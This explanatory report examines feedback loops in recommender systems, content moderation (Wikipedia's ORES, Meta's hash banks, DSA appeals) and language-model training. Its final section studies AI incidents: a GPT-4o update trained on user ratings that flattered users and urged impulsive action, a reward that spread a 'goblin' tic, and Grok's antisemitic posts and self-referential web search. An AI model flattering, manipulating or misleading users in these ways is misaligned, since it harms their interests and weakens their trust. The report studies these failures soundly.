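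In another experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a moderate person's history. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 of these videos. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and the homepage adjusted more slowly for bots that had first watched 120 far-right videos. This is direct evidence that viewing history changes later recommendations, and that the effect fades when the viewing changes.

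The experiments are less conclusive about taste. YouTube was already recommending videos to the real people when they built up their viewing histories, so the study compares recommendations alone with recommendations plus personal choice. It doesn't show what these people would have watched without recommendations. A bot that picks at random also can't reproduce a loop in which a person always chooses the most extreme of several suggestions. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which could have affected how YouTube responded.

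### Why the results differ

YouTube's changes in 2019 may explain only part of the conflict between the results, though its critics and defenders often cite them. The changes could have affected the results of the studies by Chen and colleagues and the studies that used bots, which came later. But three of the four years in the first Nielsen panel came before the changes, and that study also found no drift towards the far right within viewing sessions.

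Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, offer an explanation for the disagreement between crawls and panels that doesn't depend on their dates. They simulated 600 users with fixed political tastes and a recommender that suggested videos similar users had watched. When users started with one far-right video and then picked at random from their recommendations, the far-right share of those recommendations rose from 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users picked according to taste, they watched no more extreme content than they would have chosen from the full catalogue. Both kinds of study can therefore be right, because crawlers click on niche videos that most people would skip.

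The model shows that this explanation is possible, but not that it is true of YouTube. It also leaves out the version of the loop in which recommendations change users' tastes, because its simulated users' tastes are fixed. Audits with test accounts miss this version too, because the accounts have no tastes to change.

The designs also test different parts of the loop:

| Study | Data | Period | What the design can show |
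| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faddoul and colleagues | 8 million recommendations | 2018–2020 | What YouTube recommends to a visitor with no history |
| Kaiser and Rauchfleisch | 12,341 channels | Published 2019 | Which channels and videos YouTube connects |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | 72 million comments | 2006–2018 | How audiences move, but not why |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, panel | 309,813 people | 2016–2019 | How many views could come from recommendations |
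| Chen and colleagues | 1,181 people | 2020 | Which recommendations people see and follow |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots | 125 viewing histories | Early 2023 | How one account's history changes its recommendations |

No outsider has observed retraining. If YouTube's recommendations change from one month to the next, the cause may be new viewing data or a decision by its engineers, and outsiders can't tell which. The bots can reveal a loop within one account, but not one that runs through all users' records, as the loop involving videos of children probably did.

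### Short-video feeds

TikTok's main feed plays one video after another, so users respond mostly by watching or skipping. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 test accounts with American internet addresses in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account had an assigned interest, such as vaccination, climate change, the flat-earth theory or American politics, and usually a side to support. It spent a day searching for matching videos and then 9 or 15 days on the feed. A language model used each video's description and a transcript to judge whether it matched the account's interests. The account watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped the rest.

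The accounts came across more than 80,000 different videos. TikTok adapted more strongly to an interest in cooking, which Pecher and colleagues included as a neutral comparison, than to most of the divisive topics. It tended to steer accounts away from vaccines and climate change but reinforced an interest in American politics. Within the divisive topics, it generally recommended videos that agreed with the account's side, although its political recommendations also drifted towards left-leaning videos.

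This is evidence of a loop within some accounts, because their behaviour changed the feed and the feed supplied the next videos they reacted to. But the two main groups had only four accounts for each combination of topic and side. The accounts also liked and bookmarked every matching video, which few people do, so the feed may adapt more slowly to a typical user than it did in the study.

The leftward drift is surprising, because Pecher and colleagues cite audits from the 2024 American election that found TikTok favouring right-leaning videos. One audit found this even for accounts trained on left-leaning videos. Political events may explain the reversal, or TikTok may have changed its algorithm. Either way, an audit's result can be out of date within a year or so. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, notes the same weakness. Pecher and colleagues also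 cite a study of YouTube Shorts videos about Taiwan's presidential election and the South China Sea dispute, which found that recommendations quickly moved on to entertainment. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) used 120 test accounts on X and found that right-leaning accounts gained most from recommendations to people who didn't follow them.

Looking at a TikTok feed can change it, because the app plays videos automatically and may count them as watched. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) avoids this by requesting the list of recommended videos from TikTok's servers and closing the session before anything plays. The study checked 25 accounts this way and excluded those whose feeds still didn't match their assigned politics after retraining. Excluding them makes sense in a study of comments, but in a study of the feed itself it would remove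 the accounts with the weakest feedback.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) copies test accounts after a shared training period, then compares copies that use "Not Interested" with copies that do not. This isolates the effect of the button, much as the YouTube bots isolated the effect of a change in viewing.

### Access to platform data

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms, one of which is to ask a platform directly for data that is already public. The European Commission has found that X broke this rule by delaying applications, imposing tight quotas and blocking independent data collection, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The Commission gave X until mid-April 2026 to submit an action plan.

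The other route is more useful for studying feedback loops because it covers private data. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* explains that this includes personalised recommendation histories and internal documents. Researchers could use these to compare what a platform recommended with what people watched, and perhaps to find out when it retrained its software. National regulators vet the applicants, and Ireland's regulator does much of this work because most of the platforms are based there. The research must concern systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors.

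Applications for access to platform data opened on 29 October 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). By 20 May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet received data, Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. Tech Policy Press' *Time to deliver* calculates that the process can take up to 175 working days. Fewer than 150 had passed since applications opened, so the wait isn't necessarily a sign of obstruction.

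## Appeals and threshold studies in content moderation

Large platforms have more posts than anyone can read, so they use software filters to find the ones that break their rules. A filter scores each post, and human moderators mostly check those with high scores. Engineers can then use the moderators' decisions to train or adjust the next filter.

Suppose 5% of posts in each of two dialects break the rules. The filter sends moderators a random 40% of the posts in dialect A but only 10% of those in dialect B, and the moderators remove every violation they see. They then record violations in 2% of A's posts and 0.5% of B's, so a filter trained on these records would rate dialect A as four times as risky. This is another case of selective labels. If the share of posts reviewed in each dialect is set in proportion to its recorded rate, the imbalance persists without growing, as in the urn model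 with equal crime rates. It grows if a higher score also makes moderators more willing to remove harmless posts.

Moderation needs some feedback to work. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026), a theory paper, compares the moderator to a controller in engineering, which observes a system, acts on it and observes it again. This feedback becomes a problem when most of the observations come from the filter's own flags.

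Outsiders can study this best on Wikipedia, where the history of edits and removals is public.

### How ORES scores an edit

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and most changes appear immediately. Volunteers called patrollers look for bad edits and revert (undo) them. From around 2015, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, offered them ORES, a service that typically scores an edit in about a second. Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, describe its main model for patrollers, which estimates the probability that an edit is damaging, and a separate model that estimates whether the editor meant well.

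Volunteers labelled the training data by judging samples of edits in a tool that hid who had made them. The engineers also used edits by established editors, which they assumed were harmless. In a set of 19,445 labelled edits from English Wikipedia, the model marked 1,125 as damaging. Volunteers had labelled only 412 of those as damaging, and the model missed another 331 damaging edits.

An interface called RCFilters shows the scores as coloured dots on the page where patrollers watch recent changes. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". The red cut-off produces few false alarms but misses a lot of damage, while the yellow one misses little damage but produces many false alarms. In one example from English Wikipedia, a cut-off of about 0.3 catches three-quarters of damaging edits and saves patrollers almost 90% of the checking, but fewer than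 a quarter of the edits it flags are damaging.

Complaints revealed several early problems. Soon after the launch, editors reported that the scores were unfair to people who edited without an account. The engineers rescored a set of test edits as if unregistered editors had made all of them, and the model marked nearly every edit as damaging. They switched to a different kind of model, which could still tell good edits from bad ones in the same test. On Italian Wikipedia, patrollers started a page to list false alarms and within hours began to see patterns, such as the software treating "ha", the Italian for "has", as laughter.

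On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer built PatruBOT, which automatically reverted edits with high ORES scores. Its cut-off was too low, and confused editors asked the ORES team why the software was rejecting their edits. Editors checked the bot's reverts together and agreed it made too many mistakes, and an administrator blocked it. In each of these cases, people could see the errors and had a way to get them fixed, though none was a proven feedback loop.

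### Edits just above and below a cut-off

Patrollers revert flagged edits more often than unflagged ones, but flagged edits are also worse on average. To separate the two, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, compared edits whose scores fell within 0.03 of a cut-off. An edit just above the line gets a flag and one just below doesn't, although they should be about equally bad. The study covered 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020 and counted reverts made within 48 hours. (Halfaker had led the development of ORES.)

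The flags had a large effect. At the "maybe damaging" line, the share of edits that patrollers reverted jumped from about 6% to 17%. At "likely damaging" it jumped from about 25% to 47%, and at "very likely damaging" from about 73% to 80%. The effect also depended on whether the editor had an account:

| Cut-off | Editor | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
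| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Without a flag, patrollers reverted unregistered editors two to three times as often as registered editors with similar scores. Flags nearly closed this gap, mainly because patrollers began to catch edits by registered editors that they would otherwise have let pass. So the flags partly replaced a cruder rule of thumb, which was to suspect unregistered editors.

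But the flags didn't help every group that patrollers might distrust. At the lowest cut-off, a flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for registered editors without a profile page, who are usually newer, and from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. Unregistered editors made about 87% of the edits with scores near the "likely damaging" line, so most of the extra reverts there were still of their edits.

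The jump at the lowest threshold is surprisingly large, since patrollers see yellow flags only if they turn them on. ORES scores were public, so other software may have acted at the same threshold, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues know some bots did at the highest one. Patrollers also have limited time, so some of the jump may come from their paying less attention to edits just below the threshold than they would have without flags. The researchers tried to compare reverts before and after ORES arrived, but the numbers fluctuated too much to be useful.

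The study also can't show whether flags made more patrollers look at an edit or made them judge it more harshly. The share of reverts that a third editor undid provides a partial check. For unregistered editors, this share fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.1% to 2.8%, so the flags don't seem to have caused many bad reverts. But the third editor may have seen the same flag and trusted it too.

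This is strong evidence for the first two steps of a feedback loop, because the flags changed what patrollers did and each revert went into Wikipedia's records. If engineers had trained the next model on those reverts, it would have learned that edits just above the old threshold were about three times as likely to be damaging as nearly identical edits just below it. The ORES damage models instead learned from separate judgements by volunteers, which removed the most obvious way for the reverts to influence the software.

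ORES's article-quality models are more exposed to feedback loops because, for some languages, they learn from the quality ratings that editors have left on articles. If those editors see the model's prediction before rating an article, the prediction will influence the next set of labels. Halfaker and Geiger don't report testing for this.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues released their results in June 2020, about five years after ORES went into use but only three months after their data ended.

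### Good-faith newcomers

Moderation can also change later data by driving people away, as in the sampling loops that Pagan and colleagues describe. On Wikipedia this worry is older than ORES. In 2006 an administrator called Tawker built the first bot for reverting vandalism, after people began adding references to the cartoon character Squidward across the encyclopedia. A later bot, ClueBot NG, used machine learning to revert more than 40,000 edits a month, typically within five seconds. Another program, Huggle, queued suspicious edits for human patrollers, who could reject each one with one click.

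Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, studied what happened to well-meaning newcomers. With help from volunteers, they read the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates, and separated the well-meaning newcomers from the vandals.

Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. The proportion of newcomers who meant well stayed roughly constant from 2006 onwards, so a decline in their quality doesn't explain these changes.

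It's less clear how much of the loss was due to the tools, but they probably explain only part of it. Among well-meaning newcomers whose edits were reverted, the share reverted with a tool rose from 0% in 2006 to 40% in 2010. Retention fell most steeply when the tools were only starting to spread.

Halfaker and colleagues also directly estimated the effect of using a tool to revert edits. For well-meaning newcomers, having an edit reverted was associated with about 40% lower odds of staying, and the odds were a further 88% lower if the revert was made with a tool. The 88% figure is very uncertain, because the data are consistent with anything from a 3% to a 99% reduction. In a larger sample of 100,000 newcomers, the extra reduction was about 50%, with little uncertainty, but that sample included vandals. Patrollers may also have used tools on the worst edits, made by people who were less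 likely to stay anyway.

One reason newcomers might leave is that they often got no reply when they tried to discuss a revert. Patrollers who had used Huggle replied only 7% of the time, while those who had reverted by hand replied more than half the time. Over 900 newcomers tried to discuss a revert made by a bot, and none of the major bots could reply.

A loop is plausible because some of the newcomers who left would have become patrollers. With fewer patrollers, Wikipedia would rely more on fast tools, which might drive away more newcomers. Halfaker and colleagues provide evidence that the tools drive newcomers away, but didn't test whether losing newcomers makes Wikipedia rely more on the tools.

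Their study came out about six years after the first anti-vandalism bot. In 2011, Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl had already shown in *Don't Bite the Newbies*, using 400,000 revisions, that reverts made newcomers contribute less. Most of the data had been public all along, so the delay was mainly because no one had asked the question sooner.

### The Colombian police cartoon

Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have found to break the rules on Facebook and Instagram. Software converts each banked image into a string of data called a hash and can automatically remove any post that matches it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described in its ruling *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) what happened when a harmless image got into a bank.

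In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon modelled on the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground. A reviewer mistakenly added the image to a bank meant for content related to criminal organisations, and in January 2022 software removed the post.

Meta removed other copies too. In total, 215 users appealed and 210 won, but the image stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing it. The Colombian user lost the appeal because Meta decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, a decision it later called another mistake. The successful appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the Colombian user's post, but Meta still hadn't taken the image out of the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case.

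Meta calculated how many posts it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number, saying it didn't accurately reflect the quality of the system. Readers can't tell much about the scale of the error from the 215 appeals alone. Meta removed about 2,150 posts if one in ten affected users appealed, and about 21,500 if one in a hundred did.

This looks like one error copied many times rather than a self-reinforcing loop. In a loop, the removals would make later removals more likely, for example by adding similar images to the bank. A loop could have formed through the reviewers. Meta told the Board that banks can also guide reviewers when they look at a matching image, so a reviewer who saw that the cartoon was in a bank might have rejected an appeal for that reason. But reviewers accepted 98% of the appeals, so few can have been swayed.

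Successful appeals should have created a self-negating loop by leading Meta to remove the image from the bank, which would have stopped the removals. Meta had an alert for this purpose, but nobody acted on it in time.

An error in a bank could also spread beyond one company. In a comment to the Board, CDT (2022), a digital rights group, pointed out that Meta takes part in a hash database shared by several companies, and that it was unclear whether Meta kept that database separate from its own banks. CDT thought the cartoon probably didn't qualify for the shared database.

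Meta said in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (last updated in June 2023), that more of its teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals so that reviewers can check it again. Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that the rates would be misleading because later moderation steps may correct a bank's mistakes. In this case, the later steps corrected individual posts but did not fix the cause, though Meta's argument may hold for some errors.

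Meta's own system detected the problem around the time of the removal in January 2022. The correction took at least another month, and the public learned the details in September. The full detection delay can't be calculated because the date the reviewer added the cartoon to the bank is unknown.

### What appeals can show

Appeals are now common enough in Europe to be a large source of evidence. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed through the platforms' own procedures. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, the blogger Maynard calculates a figure of 39% for the second half of 2025, counting partial reversals, though a few companies account for most of the cases.

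The reversal rate among appeals can differ from the error rate among all removals, because users choose whether to appeal. Suppose a filter removes 10,000 posts and 2,000 of the removals are wrong. If users appeal 5% of the wrong removals and 1% of the correct ones, the platform gets 180 appeals. If it judges them all correctly, it reverses 100, or 56%, although only 20% of the removals were wrong.

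The same example shows why appeals are a weak defence against a loop. If engineers correct the training labels for those 100 posts, 1,900 harmless posts are still labelled "violation". Appeals come only from people who noticed the removal, knew how to object and thought it worth the effort, a problem that Stripe's random releases of blocked payments avoid. If one group of users seldom appeals, the filter's mistakes about that group will stay in the data.

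Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Where the Centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 52% of cases about removed posts and 63% of cases about posts the platform had left up. The second figure is useful because appeals against removals can't show what a filter missed.

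Appeals Centre Europe saw the content in only 28% of its cases. In the other 72%, the platform didn't send it, and the Centre decided for the user by default. Adding those defaults to the reviewed cases would give an overturn rate of 88%, which would reflect missing content more than bad moderation. The problem is worst for suspended accounts, where the Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes but could review the content in fewer than 150.

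### Missing data on commercial platforms

There seems to be no public proof of a self-reinforcing moderation loop on any large commercial platform, and no published study that follows a deployed filter through several rounds of training on decisions that earlier versions influenced. Such loops may well exist, but the public data can't show them.

European law requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons for each restriction. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that the statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule the content broke, whether the platform used automation, and how to appeal. These requirements don't include the filter's score, cut-off or version, so outsiders can't repeat the Wikipedia comparison. They also don't cover the third link, whether the decision later became a training example.

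Platforms also send these statements to a public database, without personal data. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared 630 million of them from the second half of 2025 with the summary reports that eight platforms published for the same period. The statements can't be matched to particular posts or users. The two sources also conflict. YouTube's report lists about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules (not counting advertisements), while the database has about 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, although many were almost instantaneous.

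The reports give accuracy figures for the filters, but these are hard to interpret. Facebook reported that 96% of what its automated systems flagged was a violation and that the systems caught 52% of all violations. YouTube's corresponding figures were 86% and 0.15% for users' posts, but 96% and 99.96% for advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues don't explain the contrast. The companies may well be calculating different things, since measuring what a filter misses requires people to check posts that it let through.

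A platform could test for a feedback loop with data it already has or could easily collect. It would ask some reviewers to judge a random sample of posts, including ones the filter had passed, without seeing the filter's scores. It would then train two versions of the next filter, one on those judgements and one on its ordinary moderation decisions. If the second version gave higher scores than the first to the kinds of posts the old filter had flagged most, and the blind reviewers didn't find more violations among them, the old filter's output would have become input to the new one.

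## Incident reports on language models

Companies that make language models keep their training records private, as the large platforms do. So most public evidence of feedback loops in these models comes from incident reports, in which a company explains why its model behaved oddly, or from users who noticed something strange.

A language model's output can return to it in several ways. Companies usually train a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and then on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Earlier models may have written some of that text and some of those answers. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The scores may depend on how users rated earlier models. Even without retraining, a model that searches the web can find text about its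 own past behaviour.

### The goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to check those words too. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company didn't find this alarming at the time. It hasn't published the starting rate, so both words may still have been rare.

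Mentions of the creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time both staff and users noticed. A second analysis compared responses by the "personality" users had chosen for ChatGPT. One option, Nerdy, instructed the model to be a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

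The instruction alone might have explained this, since a model told to be playful will probably use sillier metaphors. To find out whether training had strengthened the habit, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compare those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give the creature answers higher scores. The figure doesn't show how much higher, or whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or playful answers that happened to contain them, though training would have reinforced the creatures either way.

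OpenAI had applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instruction. But during training, as mentions increased under that instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the rate had doubled from 4% to 8% with the instruction, it might have doubled from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. This is good evidence that a habit rewarded in one setting had spread to others.

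Spreading is different from feeding back, however. OpenAI describes the feedback loop in five steps, and the evidence for them varies:

| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Training rewards a playful style | Known, because OpenAI designed the reward to do this |
| Some of the rewarded answers contain the tic | Measured in the comparison of scores |
| The tic appears more often in answers the model writes during training | Measured with and without the Nerdy instruction |
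| Those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning | Partly measured: many of GPT-5.5's examples contained "goblin" or "gremlin" |
| The model uses the tic even more | Inferred |

The fourth step is only partly measured because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the examples contained creatures or how many of those came from a model. OpenAI reports one result that suggests the last step happened. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. A loop through the training examples would have this effect. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it may have picked up the habit directly from the faulty reward rather than from older models' answers.

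OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by training two copies of a model, one with the creature examples and one without, but it doesn't report having done so. Its fix can't tell them apart either, because it both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. So OpenAI has shown that a reward had an unintended effect and that the affected words reached the next model's training data, but not that those data made the habit worse.

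OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. When staff began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed that it mentioned goblins and added an instruction not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction became public with Codex's open-source code. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, it appeared twice in a system prompt of more than 3,500 words.

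Outsiders then started looking for goblins. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reports that one user found an agent running on GPT-5.5 had used the word several times in a single day. Arena, a site where people compare models, published a chart of creature words in GPT models' answers over time, which confirmed the trend. But the blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, which discusses the chart, also describes about an hour of simple test questions that produced no unprompted mentions of goblins. Because the habit is rare, a few questions can easily miss it even when it is easy to see in a large volume of traffic.

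OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April 2026. It had found the rise in the use of "goblin" in the same month that users complained about GPT-5.1, though it says the habit may have started earlier. It did not trace the habit to the Nerdy reward until GPT-5.4, roughly four months later. By then it was too late to keep the habit out of the next model, which was already in training.

Researchers can study the spread of such habits more cleanly in small models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) had the open model Qwen3-4B answer thousands of ordinary questions as a nerdy mentor who always mentions goblins. It used only the answers that mentioned a goblin as training data, so the researchers knew exactly which examples had taught the habit.

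### When training on model output amplifies a bias

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) shows when a model that learns from its own output becomes more extreme and when it doesn't. In one example, a dataset contains photos of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the more likely label calls all of them nurses. If people post photos with those labels and a company trains the next model on them, the share labeled as nurses in the data rises. If the model instead labels a random two-thirds as nurses, the share stays the same.

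Suppose that each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the latest model, and that a newly trained model exaggerates the bias in its training data by at most $\delta$. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total amplification can then never exceed

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

If the model labels 80% of the new examples and $\delta$ is 2 percentage points, the bias can grow by at most 10 points, however many rounds there are. If it labels half of them, the limit is 4 points. The growth is limited because the new human examples keep pulling the data back towards the original distribution. The proof assumes those examples remain as good as the first ones and the exaggeration doesn't get worse as the dataset grows.

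The experiments mostly behaved as the formula predicts. An image classifier was trained on a collection in which half the pictures were dogs. With the model supplying 80% of new labels, its share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. Bias was much worse for photos of activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, and this rose to 97% after 16 rounds.

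For text, the results depended heavily on how the model chose its words. Taori and Hashimoto retrained a small language model, GPT-2, for 13 rounds and counted quotation marks, which were common in its repetitive passages. When the model drew words at random according to their predicted probabilities, leaving out the least likely ones, the average number per passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most likely text overall, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. This second increase exceeded the formula's limit, probably because they had estimated $\delta$ from the first model alone, which can make the estimate too low.

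The goblin case differs from random sampling in an important way, because a reward helps decide which answers the model learns from. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention goblins, and a company generates answers in pairs and trains the next model only on the higher-scoring answer of each pair. If a goblin answer beats an ordinary one half the time, the share stays at 1%. If it wins 60% of the time, a share $p$ becomes

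$$p' = p + 0.2\,p(1-p),$$

so the share grows by almost a fifth each round and reaches 5.9% after ten. The numbers are invented, but they show that a slight preference in the scoring is enough to make a stable process self-reinforcing.

Later research has concentrated on what happens when model output displaces human text in training data. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained indiscriminately on model output lose the rare parts of the original distribution, an effect known as model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that adding model output to the real data, instead of replacing the real data with it, can prevent this. That agrees with the formula, in which the limit on amplification disappears only when $m$ is zero.

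Bias can grow before a model's collapse is obvious. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions. In one version of the experiment, the model then went through five rounds of completing biographies from their opening words and learning from the results, with each new set replacing the last. A measure of how unequally it recognised men's and women's professions rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. By the fifth round, the bias measure was 19.4 and the knowledge score had fallen from 42% to 32%.

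In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The same measure rose to 18.8, then fell back to about where it had started. By then the model scored no better than chance on the knowledge test, so the fall was not much of an improvement.

Proskurina and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text using each round's training data, which the previous model had largely written. By this measure, the model seemed to improve steadily in both versions, but a model can easily do well at predicting text like its own. Similarly, the video platform in Hardt's example ends up predicting viewing times that it helped to produce.

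### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fuller of OpenAI's two posts on the incident, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably made the model more agreeable.

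The three links here are that users rated a model's answers, their ratings went into the training data, and those data helped shape the next model. The evidence for the last link is limited because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI gives no results for the same update without the user ratings. Its early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

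The case shows at most one cycle of a feedback loop. For the loop to reinforce itself, users would have had to rate the flattering answers highly, and OpenAI would have had to train an even more flattering model on those ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update before that could happen. Another cycle was a real possibility, however, because the small group of users who tried the update before launch had liked it.

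That trial was supposed to catch bad updates, but one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that OpenAI had added to the training. The model had been trained to earn approval, so it did well on this measure. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and launched the update because the users in the trial liked it. OpenAI's shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

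OpenAI found the problem by monitoring early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April, three days after the rollout began, the company was convinced that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a fuller explanation on 2 May. It also promised to test for flattery before future launches and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the ratings look good.

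The ratings came from many users, but a model can also store what one person tells it and use it in later conversations. OpenAI had seen cases in which this memory made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general. (Agents that reread their own notes raise a similar concern.)

### Grok's surname

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted a series of antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". PolitiFact later collected some of the comments. The likely cause was a new instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI removed the instruction the same day, but by then the name had become a meme.

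Five days later Riley Goodside, an X user, posted that the new Grok 4 Heavy gave its surname as "Hitler". Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post. Other users got the same answer. TechIssuesToday (2025) reports that one of them, Simon Smith, suggested the same day that the earlier incident had caused it. xAI confirmed this on 15 July in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web and found the meme.

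This case has all three links. An earlier Grok's posts led people to write about "MechaHitler", their posts and articles changed what a web search would find, and the search results changed a later Grok's answer. The evidence for the third link is mainly xAI's explanation, because the published answer was a single word and didn't show what the model had searched for. But the explanation fits the dates, since five days was probably too short for the meme to have reached Grok 4 through retraining.

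There is separate evidence that Grok 4 tended to look up answers about itself. When users asked for its opinion on divisive subjects, its visible reasoning showed it searching for Musk's posts, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The surname search was a feedback loop because it found text that an earlier Grok had caused, but the searches for Musk's opinions were not, because Musk wrote those posts himself.

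It is less clear whether the loop was self-reinforcing. News of the surname would have added web pages linking Grok to Hitler, which could have made the same search result more likely. But xAI had changed the instructions by 15 July, and nobody measured whether Grok was giving the answer more often. The new instructions told Grok to avoid searching for outside sources about its own identity and not to trust them. This addressed the third link, since xAI couldn't remove the meme from the web.

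This incident required the least access to detect of those at OpenAI and xAI. Users asked a short question, saw a shocking answer and already knew the history that explained it. A loop that slightly changed Grok's description of an obscure subject would have been much harder to recognise.

### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, and hardly any of them wrote for its edition of Wikipedia. People who didn't know the language filled much of it with machine translations. Kenneth Wehr, a volunteer who tried to rescue the site, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic to outsiders but were often wrong or unreadable. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, drawing on a 2025 MIT report, describes the danger as a "doom loop" in which bad translations go online, companies train new models on them, and those models produce more bad translations.

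The first two links are well supported. Wikimedia's Language Committee, which decides whether to open or close language editions, reviewed the site and described most of its articles as short or unintelligible. According to its decision, reposted as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the machine-written text came first from experimental Greenlandic translation software and later from tools such as Google Translate. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and the one active administrator had to keep finding and deleting nonsense.

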